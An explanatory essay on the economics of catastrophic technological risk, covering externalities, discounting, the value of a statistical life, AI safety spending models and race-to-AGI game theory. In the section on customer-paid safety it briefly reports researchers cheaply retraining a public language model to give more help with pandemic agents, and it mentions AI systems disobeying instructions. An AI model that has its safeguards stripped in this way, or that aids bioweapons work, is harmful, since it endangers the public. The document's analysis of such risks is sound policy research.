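# Can the Market Be Trusted to Weigh Catastrophic and Irreversible Consequences of New Technology?

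## What would it mean for a market to weigh a catastrophe?

Private companies create much of the world's new technology for profit. Most of it can do only limited damage, but a few technologies might do harm too large for any company to pay for and too lasting for any later generation to repair. Recent economic writing on the subject deals mostly with advanced artificial intelligence and engineered pathogens. Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, reviews that writing in the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026). He cites a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in which the median estimate of the chance of human extinction, or of a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording of the question.

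Welfare economics studies how well an economic arrangement serves everyone it affects, including whether the pursuit of profit takes such harm into account. Saying that a market "weighs" the harm is shorthand for saying that the people who buy and sell face the costs of their decisions when they make them.

### How a price carries a cost

Market prices often convey information about scarcity. *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) gives the example of tin. If a source of tin fails, or someone finds a new use for the metal, its price rises. Manufacturers then use less tin or switch to substitutes, whose prices also rise, and nearly all of them do this without knowing what happened to the tin.

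Wages work similarly, since a firm that wants an engineer has to offer about as much as she could earn elsewhere. Customers also impose a cost, because a firm whose kettles catch fire will sell fewer of them. In each case, somebody has something the firm wants (metal, labour or money) and can withhold it. A firm leaves a cost out of its calculations when the person who bears it has nothing to withhold and no way to make the firm pay.

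Suppose a workshop sells an article for $100 and spends $80 on labour and tin to make it. The smoke from making it does $30 of damage to the neighbours. The private cost, which the workshop bears, is $80. The social cost, which counts everybody's losses, is $110. Each article makes the owner $20 richer, but if it is worth only $100 to the buyer, it leaves the owner, workers, customers and neighbours together $10 poorer.

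The smoke damage is an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the transaction. Helbling (2010), in *What Are Externalities?*, counts externalities among the main reasons governments intervene in the economy. The idea goes back to the Cambridge economist Arthur Pigou, who wrote in *The Economics of Welfare* that industrialists are generally interested only in the private product of their operations. He described the case in which one person, while serving a paying customer, also harms third parties who cannot enforce compensation. If the neighbours could charge the workshop $30 an article, the owner would internalise the damage, meaning he would bear it himself and factor it into his decision. He would either stop production or fit a $5 filter and keep a profit of $15.

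The accounts can leave out benefits too. A telescope that finds an incoming asteroid in time protects people who never paid for it. Economists call this kind of benefit a public good, and a lower risk of extinction is another example.

Weighing a risk of death against a profit requires putting a monetary value on the deaths. Economists use the value of a statistical life, which they infer from what people pay for small reductions in risk. If each of 1,000 people would pay $14,200 to eliminate a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one death on average. The value of a statistical life would then be $14.2 million, though this is not the price at which anyone would agree to die. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department updates each year, currently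 uses this figure.

Suppose a new technology has a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing a million people. The expected toll is 1,000 deaths, or $14.2 billion at $14.2 million per death. The market weighs this catastrophe if the developer, when deciding whether to proceed, faces a cost of about that size, whether as a tax, an insurance premium or the prospect of a lawsuit. A developer who expects to earn $5 billion will then give up the project or look for a safer design. But one who expects to earn $20 billion will go ahead, so even a market that weighed catastrophes perfectly would still run some risk of them.

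Timing also matters, because future gains and losses are marked down against present ones at a yearly rate called the discount rate. HM Treasury's *Discounting Green Book supplementary guidance* (2026), which British officials use to appraise public projects, sets a standard rate of 3.5 percent, so £1 million of damage thirty years from now counts as about £356,000 today. The news site WDEZ reported that the Treasury has since said it will cut the rate to 3 percent. More than half of the 3.5 points reflects an expectation that people will be richer later, so losing a pound will matter less to them. That reasoning does not apply to years of life, and the guidance sets a rate of 1.5 percent for effects on health and life.

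### Three kinds of harm

Economists have long studied disasters from which societies recover, such as recessions, wars and pandemics. Output falls and people die, but the survivors rebuild. Other harms are irreversible but limited. When another species dies out, the loss is permanent, but people go on living in a world with one species fewer. Human extinction would be both catastrophic and irreversible. Leigh puts any disaster that would permanently prevent recovery in the same class.

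He marks the difference with one extra term in a standard formula for the welfare of a society over time:

$$W = E\int_0^\infty e^{-\rho t}\,u(c_t)\,S_t\,dt$$

Here $c_t$ is consumption at time $t$, $u(c_t)$ is the wellbeing people get from it, and $\rho$ is the discount rate. The integral adds up wellbeing over all future time, and $E$ averages over the possible outcomes. $S_t$ is the survival term, which is 1 while humanity lasts and 0 afterwards. A war lowers $c_t$ for some years, and the loss of a species lowers it slightly in every later year, but $S_t$ stays at 1 in both cases. Extinction sets $S_t$ to 0. Because $S_t$ multiplies everything else, every later year then adds nothing to the total, however rich it would have been.

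We can roughly compare the sizes of losses by measuring each in years of present welfare, assuming a society whose welfare would otherwise stay constant forever.

| Harm, starting today | Loss at a 1.5% discount rate | Loss at a 5% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare halves for ten years, then recovers fully | 4.6 years | 3.9 years |
| Welfare is 1% lower for ever | 0.7 years | 0.2 years |
| Extinction | 67 years | 20 years |

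The permanent 1 percent loss comes out well below the ten bad years, so irreversibility alone does not make a harm large. These values also depend heavily on the discount rate. At 5 percent, the whole future of the species is worth twenty years of the present. Leigh thinks such rates suit streams of income but are poorly suited to survival, since a 5 percent rate would make one life today worth more than 8 billion lives five hundred years from now.

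Using the formula also means taking a side in a philosophical dispute, because it counts the wellbeing of people who do not yet exist. On what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the total view, extinction destroys the value of all the good lives that would have followed. On a strict person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, and people who never come to exist lose nothing. Extinction is still terrible on that view because it kills everyone alive, but the loss is far smaller than an endless sum.

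The survival term helps in judging a technology that brings benefits but adds a little danger. The hazard $h$ is the chance per year that humanity goes extinct, given that it has survived so far. If $h$ is constant, the chance of surviving $t$ years is $e^{-ht}$, and with level yearly welfare $u$ the formula reduces to $W = u/(\rho + h)$. If $\rho$ is 0.5 percent and $h$ is 1 percent, a figure chosen only for easy arithmetic, the future is worth about 67 years of present welfare. A technology that raises the hazard to 1.1 percent cuts this to 62.5 years. To break even, it would have to raise welfare by about 7 percent in every year that humanity survives. The firm that sells the technology profits from the improvement, but it pays for the added risk only if someone can make it do so.

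Public bodies can also get this sum wrong. HM Treasury's 3.5 percent discount rate includes 1 point for "catastrophic risk", meaning unpredictable shocks that an appraisal would otherwise leave out. That point alone takes about a quarter off the value of a benefit thirty years away. According to a UK government policy paper, a high allowance is a reason for society to consume more in the near term. This makes sense for a bypass, because a disaster that its planners cannot influence might cut its benefits short. But if a technology itself changes the chance of disaster, the same method would treat a greater danger as a reason to give the future less weight. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent review for the Treasury, recommended a standard rate of 3 percent and half that for projects that protect society against severe shocks, such as preparation for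 pandemics. For effects more than 125 years away, it recommended an explicit welfare analysis instead of a set rate.

### What the dispute is about

The case against leaving dangerous technology to the market starts from the claim that developers who work for profit ignore the ultimate consequences. The Victorian philosopher and economist Sidgwick made an early version of this claim in *The Principles of Political Economy*, where he argued that competition does not necessarily provide enough for "utilities distant in time". The market rate of interest is the price that living people demand for postponing their consumption, and he saw no reason why it should also be the right test of whether postponement is good for the community.

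The scientist Michael Nielsen (2024) argues in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* that societies can systematically under-supply safety, and that there are some kinds the market "either won't supply or is likely to oppose". Leigh agrees, pointing among other things to future people, who can neither bargain nor sue. A developer who ignores the risk of catastrophe and one who counts only a hundredth of it both count too little, but they may call for different remedies.

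Some people conclude from this that society should make certain choices of technology collectively, through a public body or an agreement that binds every developer. The idea is an old one. Pigou called government "the trustee for unborn generations" and said it had a duty to defend exhaustible natural resources, by law if necessary. According to *Pigou and Future Generations* (Collard, 1996), he believed that each generation, left to itself, invests too little for the people who come after. The case for a trustee seems stronger for a technology that might end the species than for a coal seam, because everyone bears the risk and most people never agreed to it.

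One of several answers economists give is to repair the market. Once the workshop has to pay $30 for its smoke, no official needs to decide whether workshops should exist, and the owner, who knows most about filters and fuels, finds the cheapest way to cut the damage. Hayek's argument is strong here because a central board could never gather all such local knowledge. But he allowed that a body of well-chosen experts may be best placed to handle scientific knowledge, though somebody then has to choose the experts. Much of the knowledge about a novel catastrophe is scientific, so his argument is weaker for catastrophes than for tin.

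Restraint also has drawbacks. *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies* (Baum, 2014) describes a choice between using a technology that might fail catastrophically and living without its benefits. One example is stratospheric geoengineering, which would cool the planet by spreading particles high in the atmosphere to block some sunlight. If a war or a pandemic stopped the injections, temperatures would rise rapidly and harm people already in trouble. Refusing the technology leaves people with the warming. For Baum, the right choice depends on how large the risk is and how bad life would be without the technology, so always refusing is no safer in principle than always going ahead.

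Pigou wrote that public authorities are liable to ignorance, pressure from organised groups and corruption. He also worried that elected bodies look no further than the next election, which is a serious fault if they are to act as trustees for people not yet born.

Showing that another institution would weigh a catastrophe better than markets do requires evidence about that institution, as well as evidence that markets weigh it badly. Sidgwick saw that government may still do worse where free enterprise falls short. Pigou thought a market failure made only a prima facie case for intervention, and that it was unfair to compare real businesses with the best arrangement economists in their studies can imagine. The same caution applies in reverse, since listing government failures does not add a missing cost to a developer's accounts.

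The first atomic test, in 1945, shows that people can take a gamble of this kind without a profit motive. Some of the physicists feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Baum recounts that they thought the chance exceedingly small but still called further work on the question "highly desirable" in their report. The United States government went ahead with the test, and most of the people at risk knew nothing about it.

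Sidgwick and Pigou both thought government could improve. Pigou put his hopes in special commissions whose members would serve long terms, know the industry and be largely free from electoral pressure. Sidgwick expected moral and political progress to reduce the drawbacks of state action. Where the state was still the worse choice, he looked to philanthropy and associations of consumers.

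## How much of a catastrophe does its developer bear?

A company with a dangerous technology and no rivals can spend another year on tests without being overtaken. Standard economics still predicts that it will take too much risk, because it keeps the profit if all goes well and bears only a small part of the loss if it does not. According to *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), AI developers likewise collect the gains from more powerful models but do not factor in the cost of catastrophic risk when deciding what to release and how far to scale up.

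The neighbours of the smoky workshop could complain to the owner, bargain with him or take him to court, but most of the people a catastrophe would harm can do none of these.

### The missing payers

Nearly everyone at risk is a bystander who has no contract with the developer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to its source. One of its examples is an AI system that generates intimate images of a woman without her consent, which harms her even though she may be neither its maker nor its customer. She can point to an injury, but someone who runs a 1-in-1,000 risk of dying in an engineered pandemic has not yet been injured and usually cannot sue. Billions of people face that kind of risk, and they cannot each negotiate with the developer.

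Many of the bystanders live abroad. A government can make a developer answer for harm to its own citizens, but it has less reason to protect anyone else's. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley estimate, on cautious assumptions, that cutting the chance of a catastrophe that would kill at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points over the next decade is worth $646 billion to Americans. A programme that did this for $1 trillion would be too expensive for the United States alone, but a group of countries could share the cost and gain more than they spent.

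Future people cannot bargain or sue, and the philosopher William MacAskill points out in a passage quoted by The Conversation that they cannot vote or lobby either. Markets do serve some of them indirectly. For example, a forester plants oaks that she will never fell because somebody will pay her for the half-grown trees. But this works only if there will be a later buyer, and extinction leaves none. Even a forester who foresaw extinction would count only the money she would lose on the trees, not the loss to the people who would have walked under them.

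The dead cannot collect damages either. In *Dollars and Death*, Posner and Sunstein (2005) compare American regulators, who put a value on the loss of life itself, with the courts, which in most states leave it out of damages and focus on lost income. The family of a pensioner who supported nobody may have little to claim, although the US Department of Transportation would value preventing the same death at $14.2 million. Pressman, writing in the *Hastings Law Journal*, accepts that this omission may not be a mistake if damages are meant to compensate, since nobody can compensate the dead. If they are meant to deter, the omission makes deadly activities too cheap. Limited liability makes them cheaper still by capping what a firm's owners can lose, and after an extinction no courts would exist to award damages.

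Andrew Leigh, in his Australian Treasury lecture, reduces the problem to an inequality:

$$MSB(M) > MPB(M)$$

$M$ is the effort someone makes to reduce the risk. $MSB$ is the benefit to society of a little more effort, and $MPB$ is the benefit to whoever pays for that effort. A firm stops adding safeguards when the next one costs more than it is worth to the firm, even if it would be worth far more to everyone else.

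Leigh also treats the risk as depending on two things, the stock of dangerous capability and the stock of defences against it. He expects firms to build too much capability, because it brings in profits, and too few defences, because these protect rivals and future generations, who pay nothing for them. A developer without rivals has the same problem, because its successors can copy its safety methods. The 272 experts surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) assigned primary responsibility for most AI risks to developers and to governments and other rule-makers. Yet when a developer slows down for safety, it pays for the delay, while most of the benefit goes to society.

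### A $50 billion launch

A firm worth $1 trillion expects to earn $50 billion from launching a new product. There is a chance $p$ that the launch will kill everyone, in which case the firm also loses the $1 trillion. If its owners consider only the value of the firm, they will launch whenever (in billions of dollars)

$$(1-p)\times 50 > p\times 1{,}000$$

This holds for any risk below 50/1,050, or about 4.8 percent. They would launch at 4 percent, even though a 4 percent chance of killing 8 billion people means 320 million expected deaths.

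In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) uses $10 million as the value of a statistical life, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. A 1 percent risk therefore costs 340 million Americans $34 trillion. The firm's $50 billion is 1/680 of this sum, so it justifies only 1/680 of a 1 percent risk, which is about 0.0015 percent, or 1 in 68,000.

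The firm's own limit is more than 3,000 times higher. If everyone died, Americans would lose $3,400 trillion at this rate, and the firm's $1 trillion is 0.03 percent of that. Investors who own shares across the whole economy have more to lose, but the calculation still leaves out almost all of the loss.

The gap is wider if we count foreigners. If each of the other 7.7 billion people were willing to pay only a tenth as much as an American, the acceptable risk would fall below 0.0005 percent. Counting benefits that the firm does not capture narrows the gap. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) assumes that advanced AI would raise economic growth to 30 percent a year. In its baseline, a planner acting for everyone should still refuse to develop the technology if the immediate risk of extinction is above 0.28 percent, which is one-seventeenth of the risk the firm in the example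 would accept.

The same gap affects spending on safeguards. Suppose a testing programme would cut the chance of extinction by 1 in 10,000, a reduction worth about $100 million to the firm and $340 billion to Americans. If the programme costs $1 billion, the firm will turn it down.

### Where the straight line bends

These calculations assume that people will pay in exact proportion to the size of a risk. But Shulman and Thornley explain that the value of a statistical life is often based on risks of around 1 in 10,000, and Jones's 1 percent risk is a hundred times larger. His figure of $100,000 is more than the average American produces in a year.

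Hammitt (2020), in *Valuing mortality risk in the time of covid-19*, calculates how far the proportion holds. Someone who pays for safety has less money left, so each further dollar is harder to give up. Hammitt's example is a person with $60,000 of wealth and a 1 percent chance of dying within the year. The last two columns of the table are based on different assumptions about how quickly the value of a statistical life declines as wealth falls.

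| Cut in the risk of death | In strict proportion | Value falls in line with wealth | Value falls faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $1,000 | $990 | $980 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10,000 | $9,200 | $8,000 |
| 1 in 100 | $100,000 | $48,000 | $31,000 |

Hammitt finds even $48,000 implausible, because a middle-income household spends only about $54,000 a year on everything. At $48,000, avoiding a 1 percent risk would be worth about $16 trillion to Americans, half the earlier figure.

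The limit for the launch hardly changes, however. A risk of 1 in 68,000 is small enough that the amount people would pay to avoid it stays nearly proportional to the risk, and $50 billion is $147 per American. That proportion fails for large risks, such as the 4.8 percent that the firm would accept. Hammitt's formula implies that people would pay nearly everything they own to avoid a risk that large. At $60,000 each, the total could not exceed about $20 trillion, which is still 400 times what the firm stands to gain.

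This ceiling exists only if the public has to pay the firm not to launch. If the firm instead had to buy everyone's consent, the public's wealth would not limit the price. According to slides published by ECHA, the European Union's chemicals agency, the compensation people demand for a large risk of death could be infinite.

The American judge Richard Posner, writing about the possibility that a particle accelerator might destroy the Earth, conjectured that when a risk is minuscule, people's willingness to pay to avoid it falls faster than its probability, perhaps to zero. He therefore valued a life at $50,000. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) rejects this because a life is worth the same however small the risk of losing it. Even Posner's low value would not justify the launch. It would justify a risk of only 0.3 percent, which is a sixteenth of what the firm would accept and far larger than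 the minuscule risks his conjecture covers.

A small chance of killing everyone can also mean many expected deaths. Kent's *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* examines a study that put the chance of a collider destroying the planet below 1 in 50 million. That bound allows for up to 120 expected deaths.

### What would safety be worth to the public?

Jones's main results do not depend on the straight-line approximation. He models a society that can spend part of its income for ten years to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, with each further sacrifice hurting more than the last. In the baseline, the risk is 1 percent, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk. A rough calculation that ignores both the growing sacrifice and the diminishing returns to spending gives an optimal safety budget of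 40 percent of GDP. The full model gives 15.8 percent a year, which would lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent.

Nobody knows the right inputs, so Jones ran 10 million simulations with different values. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, and it was at least 1 percent in about two-thirds of the runs. In 33.1 percent of them it was zero. Jones gives an approximate condition for spending nothing:

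$$\xi\,T \times WTP < 1$$

$WTP$ is the value of the lives that safety spending could save, measured in years of GDP. $T$ is the number of years available, and $\xi$ is the share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would eliminate. In the baseline, their product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so spending is well worthwhile. If the risk of extinction were 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, the product would be 0.3 and the best policy would be to spend nothing. Spending nothing can also be the best policy if safety research is ineffective, however great the danger.

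These figures count only the remaining years of people now alive, so Jones's case for spending more does not depend on the total view of population ethics. When he adds one future generation the size of the present population, and values each life in it at twice the remaining life of today's average American, the baseline rises from 15.8 to 29.5 percent of GDP.

Jones told Gilson (2026), in an interview for Stanford's business school, that the right amount to spend on AI safety is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". One percent of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year, and Americans were already spending over $300 billion a year on fire safety in 2014, according to *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026). Spending on AI safety is close to zero percent of world GDP, and Growiec and Prettner describe it as tiny even compared with the AI industry's own research budget. One would expect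 spending this low if developers bear little of the risk, but also if they do not believe in it.

### Would developers not protect themselves?

The people who run the firm would die with everyone else, and so would their children. This seems to give them a strong reason to be careful, which the calculation above left out because it included only the firm's money.

Suppose the firm has 5,000 employees with three close relatives each. At $10 million a life, these 20,000 lives add $200 billion to the $1 trillion at stake, which lowers the highest risk the firm would accept from 4.8 percent to 4 percent.

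An executive may well value her own life at more than $10 million. Jones values an average American's remaining life at about 180 times a year's consumption. If the launch would let the executive consume a tenth more in each of her remaining 40 years, she would gain the equivalent of four years' consumption. If she considers her own death but ignores those of the other 8 billion people, on Jones's ratio she would accept a risk of up to 4/180, or 2.2 percent. If she valued her life ten times as highly, she would still accept 0.2 percent. That limit is much stricter than the firm's balance sheet requires, but it is about 150 times the limit for Americans as a whole.

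Inventors also misjudge dangers to themselves. Thomas Midgley, who developed leaded petrol, gave himself lead poisoning with the substance he insisted was safe. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses his case to answer the claim that self-preservation will keep AI developers careful. It adds that some heads of AI companies openly acknowledge the danger and carry on. Rivalry can further weaken this motive for caution. In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), developers race even though the catastrophe would hit all of them.

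### Do customers pay for safety?

Nielsen uses the term "market-supplied safety" for the precautions that firms take to keep their customers. His best example is aviation, where deaths per passenger have fallen about 50-fold in 50 years. He sees the same process in AI. In 2016 Microsoft released the chatbot Tay, which soon learned racial slurs from its users. That failure encouraged OpenAI and Anthropic to develop training methods that make their systems behave as customers want. Nielsen believes that nearly all the work AI companies do to control their systems also serves their business goals.

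Nielsen argues that markets supply safety well when accidents harm the customers themselves, soon and visibly. They do badly when the harm takes decades to appear, as with asbestos and cigarettes, or falls on other people, as with polluted rivers and carbon dioxide. He expects much of the harm from very advanced AI to be the kind that markets handle badly. It may stay hidden for a long time, and it may come from the combined progress of many developers, so that nobody can attribute it to one firm.

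A customer can avoid the risk of a shock by refusing to buy a faulty toaster. But if she boycotts a technology that might kill everyone, she gives up its benefits and stays almost exactly as likely to die, because one lost sale will not stop the launch. Millions of customers could therefore dislike the risk of extinction and still buy the technology.

Aviation also became safe partly because people learned from crashes. After several Comets, the first commercial jets, broke up in mid-air in the 1950s, the manufacturer strengthened the cabin, but nobody would be left to redesign a technology that caused human extinction.

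Commercial safety work still offers some protection against catastrophe. An AI system that ignores its instructions is hard to sell and might be dangerous, so making it obedient helps with both problems. But an obedient system may also obey a malicious user, and safeguards against that can be fragile. Nielsen cites researchers who spent only a few hundred dollars retraining a publicly available language model so that it gave far more help with making pandemic agents. He compares safeguards inside the system to an attempt to make matches safe. Societies control fire mainly by changing the surroundings, with building codes, better materials and alarms. Markets have paid for much less of that kind of safety.

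### What if the developer doubts the danger?

A firm that sincerely believes its product is harmless would launch it even if it had to pay for every death, since it expects none. It disagrees with its critics about probability, and better incentives would not settle that disagreement unless somebody else's estimate determined what the firm had to pay.

Not every developer can give this reply. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, according to Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas website. The statement gave no probability, so a signatory could believe without contradiction that his own next product was safe.

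In the launch example, uncertainty about the risk excuses the launch only if the firm has grounds for an estimate below 1 in 68,000, or about 0.0015 percent, which is the most that $50 billion would justify. If the firm puts the risk at 0.01 percent and its critics put it at 1 percent, they disagree by a factor of a hundred, but both estimates are too high to justify the launch. Shulman and Thornley add that when there are several developers, the one that most underestimates the danger is the most likely to go ahead.

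Incentives also affect how much a firm finds out. Suppose a study would reveal whether the true risk is 0.001 percent or 1 percent. The public would want to know, because it should accept the launch at the lower risk and refuse it at the higher one. The firm would launch either way, so the study wouldn't help it decide, and even an honest firm may never learn the true risk.

Kent's remedy, which he proposed for physics experiments, is to agree on the acceptable level of risk in advance and have experts with no stake in the experiment help judge whether it meets that level. For colliders, he puts the acceptable chance of catastrophe at about 1 in a million billion per year at most. He bases this figure on existing policy for radiation hazards and gives no weight to future generations.

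## Does competition make developers take more risk?

Without rivals, the $1 trillion firm in the launch example would accept an extinction risk of up to about 4.8 percent to earn $50 billion. Now suppose that an identical second firm can launch the same product. The first firm to launch earns the whole $50 billion, and only that launch carries the extinction risk. If both firms try, each has an even chance of being first. The table shows what one firm can expect to gain or lose compared with neither firm launching.

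| What the two firms do | At a 4% risk | At a 10% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 |
| It launches, its rival holds back | +$8 billion | −$55 billion |
| It holds back, its rival launches | −$40 billion | −$100 billion |
| Both try to launch first | −$16 billion | −$78 billion |

At a 4 percent risk, the firm does better by launching whether or not its rival does. The rival reasons the same way, so the two are in a prisoner's dilemma in which both try to launch and each ends up $16 billion worse off than if both had held back.

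If the risk is 10 percent, neither firm would launch if it had no rival. A firm that expects its rival to hold back will also hold back. But a firm that expects its rival to launch faces the 10 percent risk anyway, so it may as well try for the money. Game theorists call this a coordination problem, because each firm wants to do what the other does, and both would prefer that neither launched. Much of the recent economics of AI depends on which of these two situations developers are in.

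Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) built the first formal model of such a race and warned of a "race to the precipice". In their model, each developer decides once how much safety to give up for speed and cannot react to what the others do. Several models published in 2026 drop that restriction or add details about the market.

### Why a worse disaster may not deter anyone

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* deals with the last moments of a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the intellectual work people do. One developer deploys first and becomes the leader, and the other becomes the follower. Their expected payoffs are

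$$\text{Leader} = (1-S)\,\pi V-(1-\pi)D-I$$

$$\text{Follower} = S\,\pi V-(1-\pi)D$$

Here $V$ is the value of the technology, $S$ is the follower's share of it, and $I$ is the cost of deployment. The technology is safe with probability $\pi$. If it is unsafe, each developer loses $D$.

The expected loss from catastrophe, $(1-\pi)D$, appears in both lines because the disaster ruins the follower as well. The loss therefore cancels out when a developer compares the two lines to decide whether to go first. If the winner takes everything, so that $S$ is zero, going first is better whenever $\pi V$ is greater than $I$, however large $D$ is.

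Suppose the technology is 90 percent likely to be safe, deployment costs $10 billion, and a catastrophe would cost each developer $1 trillion. Each developer would rather lead than follow once the technology is worth $11 billion, but deployment has a positive expected value for the leader only above $122 billion. The paper calls the range in between the "suicide region" because developers there deploy at an expected loss to themselves. If a catastrophe would cost each developer $2 trillion instead, the upper limit rises to $233 billion but the lower limit stays at $11 billion, so the larger potential loss doesn't deter anyone from deploying.

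Nuclear deterrence differs from the AGI model, in which waiting protects nobody. In a nuclear standoff, a country that does not strike can expect to survive, so a more destructive war gives it a stronger reason to wait.

A developer that trusts its own precautions more than its rival's has another reason to hurry. If it thinks its system is 92 percent likely to be safe and its rival's only 90 percent, going first saves it an expected $20 billion when $D$ is $1 trillion. This "saviour premium" grows with $D$, so the developers that most fear a catastrophe may be the most eager to race. The paper's examples include Elon Musk, who presented xAI as a corrective to less trustworthy competitors.

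The cancellation depends on the assumption that the rival will deploy if the developer does not, as in the last two rows of the table above. If the rival would also wait, holding back removes the risk altogether and nothing cancels. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), whose model the paper discusses, let both sides choose before the race starts. They found that mutual restraint can be stable when the expected loss from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of being first. The two models give different results about deterrence largely because one begins before the race and the other near its end.

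### Does the number of firms matter?

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. A firm that puts more into speed is more likely to reach AGI first, but its AGI is more likely to cause a catastrophe. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

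In the model, a firm's expected value from achieving AGI turns negative once the market is above a critical size, but firms still race. This can happen because a firm that drops out still suffers if another firm causes the catastrophe, as the 10 percent column of the table shows. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, that such firms may as well take part and "hope to be the one that wins".

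This may explain why some heads of AI companies call for regulation while investing billions in the technology they warn about. If every firm would prefer a slower race but none wants to slow down alone, a common rule is in their interest. Bueno de Mesquita therefore thinks their calls for regulation may not be purely public-spirited.

The same model undermines the popular remedy of limiting developers' computing power. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes AGI safer when there are few firms, because they put part of the extra into safety, but more dangerous when there are many. A cap on computing power could therefore do harm in an industry of two or three developers. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they have enough resources for both safety and progress.

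Competition can also slow firms down. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find that a first-mover advantage can cause a race to the bottom, especially if the firms' technologies are similar. However, a firm may also delay entering the market to learn from its rivals' experiments for free. In that case, fewer firms enter than would maximise their joint profits.

### When does a firm stop?

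At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed that this would be better for the world, but added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement".

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote this exchange and ask why coordination should be hard. In their model, two firms advance at the same speed, and each can stop for good at any time. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. The hazard depends only on how advanced the leading technology is, and it disappears once both firms have stopped.

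At each moment, a firm compares the hazard with the proportional increase in profits it would get from advancing a little further while its rival stands still. If another year of development would raise all its future profits by 20 percent and carry about a 10 percent chance of ending them, the firm will continue whatever its rival does. Later, when another year would raise profits by 10 percent and carry a 20 percent chance of ending them, the firm would rather stop, but only if its rival stops too.

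If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, this second stage ends the race. A firm left running alone would choose to stop, so when one stops, the other follows. Both firms know this, so neither goes beyond the point at which the two rates are equal.

Competing firms still take more risk than a monopolist would. With one set of the paper's illustrative values, a firm whose rival never got started would stop when the accumulated chance of disaster reached about 44 percent, while two evenly matched firms could continue until it reached about 78 percent. Even the monopolist's limit is very high, because a monopolist has only its own profits to lose.

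Two firms can keep racing indefinitely if each is slow to learn that the other has stopped. A firm that stops may watch its rival pull ahead for months, with the danger still rising, before the rival finds out and stops too. If the delay is long enough, neither firm gains by stopping first, and both may continue until disaster is certain. With a shorter delay, both eventually stop, although each would prefer the other to stop first.

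Trust also matters, because a firm may suspect that its rival will never stop. In a version of the model where both firms would be better off stopping at once, they always race to ruin if trust is low. With moderate trust, they may stop immediately or race to ruin. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. Better monitoring can do harm when trust is moderate, because a firm that can quickly confirm that its rival has stopped may prefer to wait for that confirmation, and then neither stops early.

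*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can pause and restart. Safety research advances at a steady speed, and the hazard appears only when the leading firm's technology gets ahead of that research. If the hazard is low, the firms always race. In a middle range, they may race or keep pace with safety research. If the hazard is high, racing is not stable. Contrary to the cancellation argument, greater danger restrains firms in this model, because each firm can see what the other is doing and respond before it is too late.

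Suppose that progress at full speed would raise both firms' profits by 10 percent a year, and that safety research moves at half that speed. Slowing to match safety research would cut their profit growth by 5 percentage points a year, so the firms do better by pacing together than by racing together once the effective hazard of the race exceeds 5 percent a year. But one firm might still do better by breaking away, and more so if firms can keep new capabilities secret until release, because it can then build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

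### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates the difference between a race and a common rule. He takes four of his starting figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and most of the others are his own assumptions. The scenario has three companies. It begins when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when AI surpasses the best human scientists in every field. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe.

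Each of the three labs in the model divides its computing power among customers, research into stronger AI (capability research) and safety research. When labs race, they put 50 percent into capability research and 5 percent into safety. Slower progress allows more time for safety knowledge to build up before the most dangerous stage, but it also prolongs the period in which AI is already dangerous. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the future profits of all three.

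The labs also compete for a commercial prize, and finishing early improves a lab's chance of winning it. A lab that finishes a year ahead of two rivals that tie with each other has a 55 percent chance of winning, compared with a one-in-three chance if all three finish together.

Gan asks how much a month's delay would have to reduce the total hazard before a lab accepted it. For a racing lab, this hurdle is

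$$Nr+\kappa(N-1)w = 0.75\%+7.5\% \approx 8.3\%$$

Here $N$ is the number of labs, $r$ is the monthly discount rate of 0.25 percent, $\kappa$ measures how strongly a month's lead improves the odds of winning, and $w$ is the prize's share of the industry's final value. Under a common rule, a reduction of only 0.25 percent, one thirty-third as much, would justify the delay.

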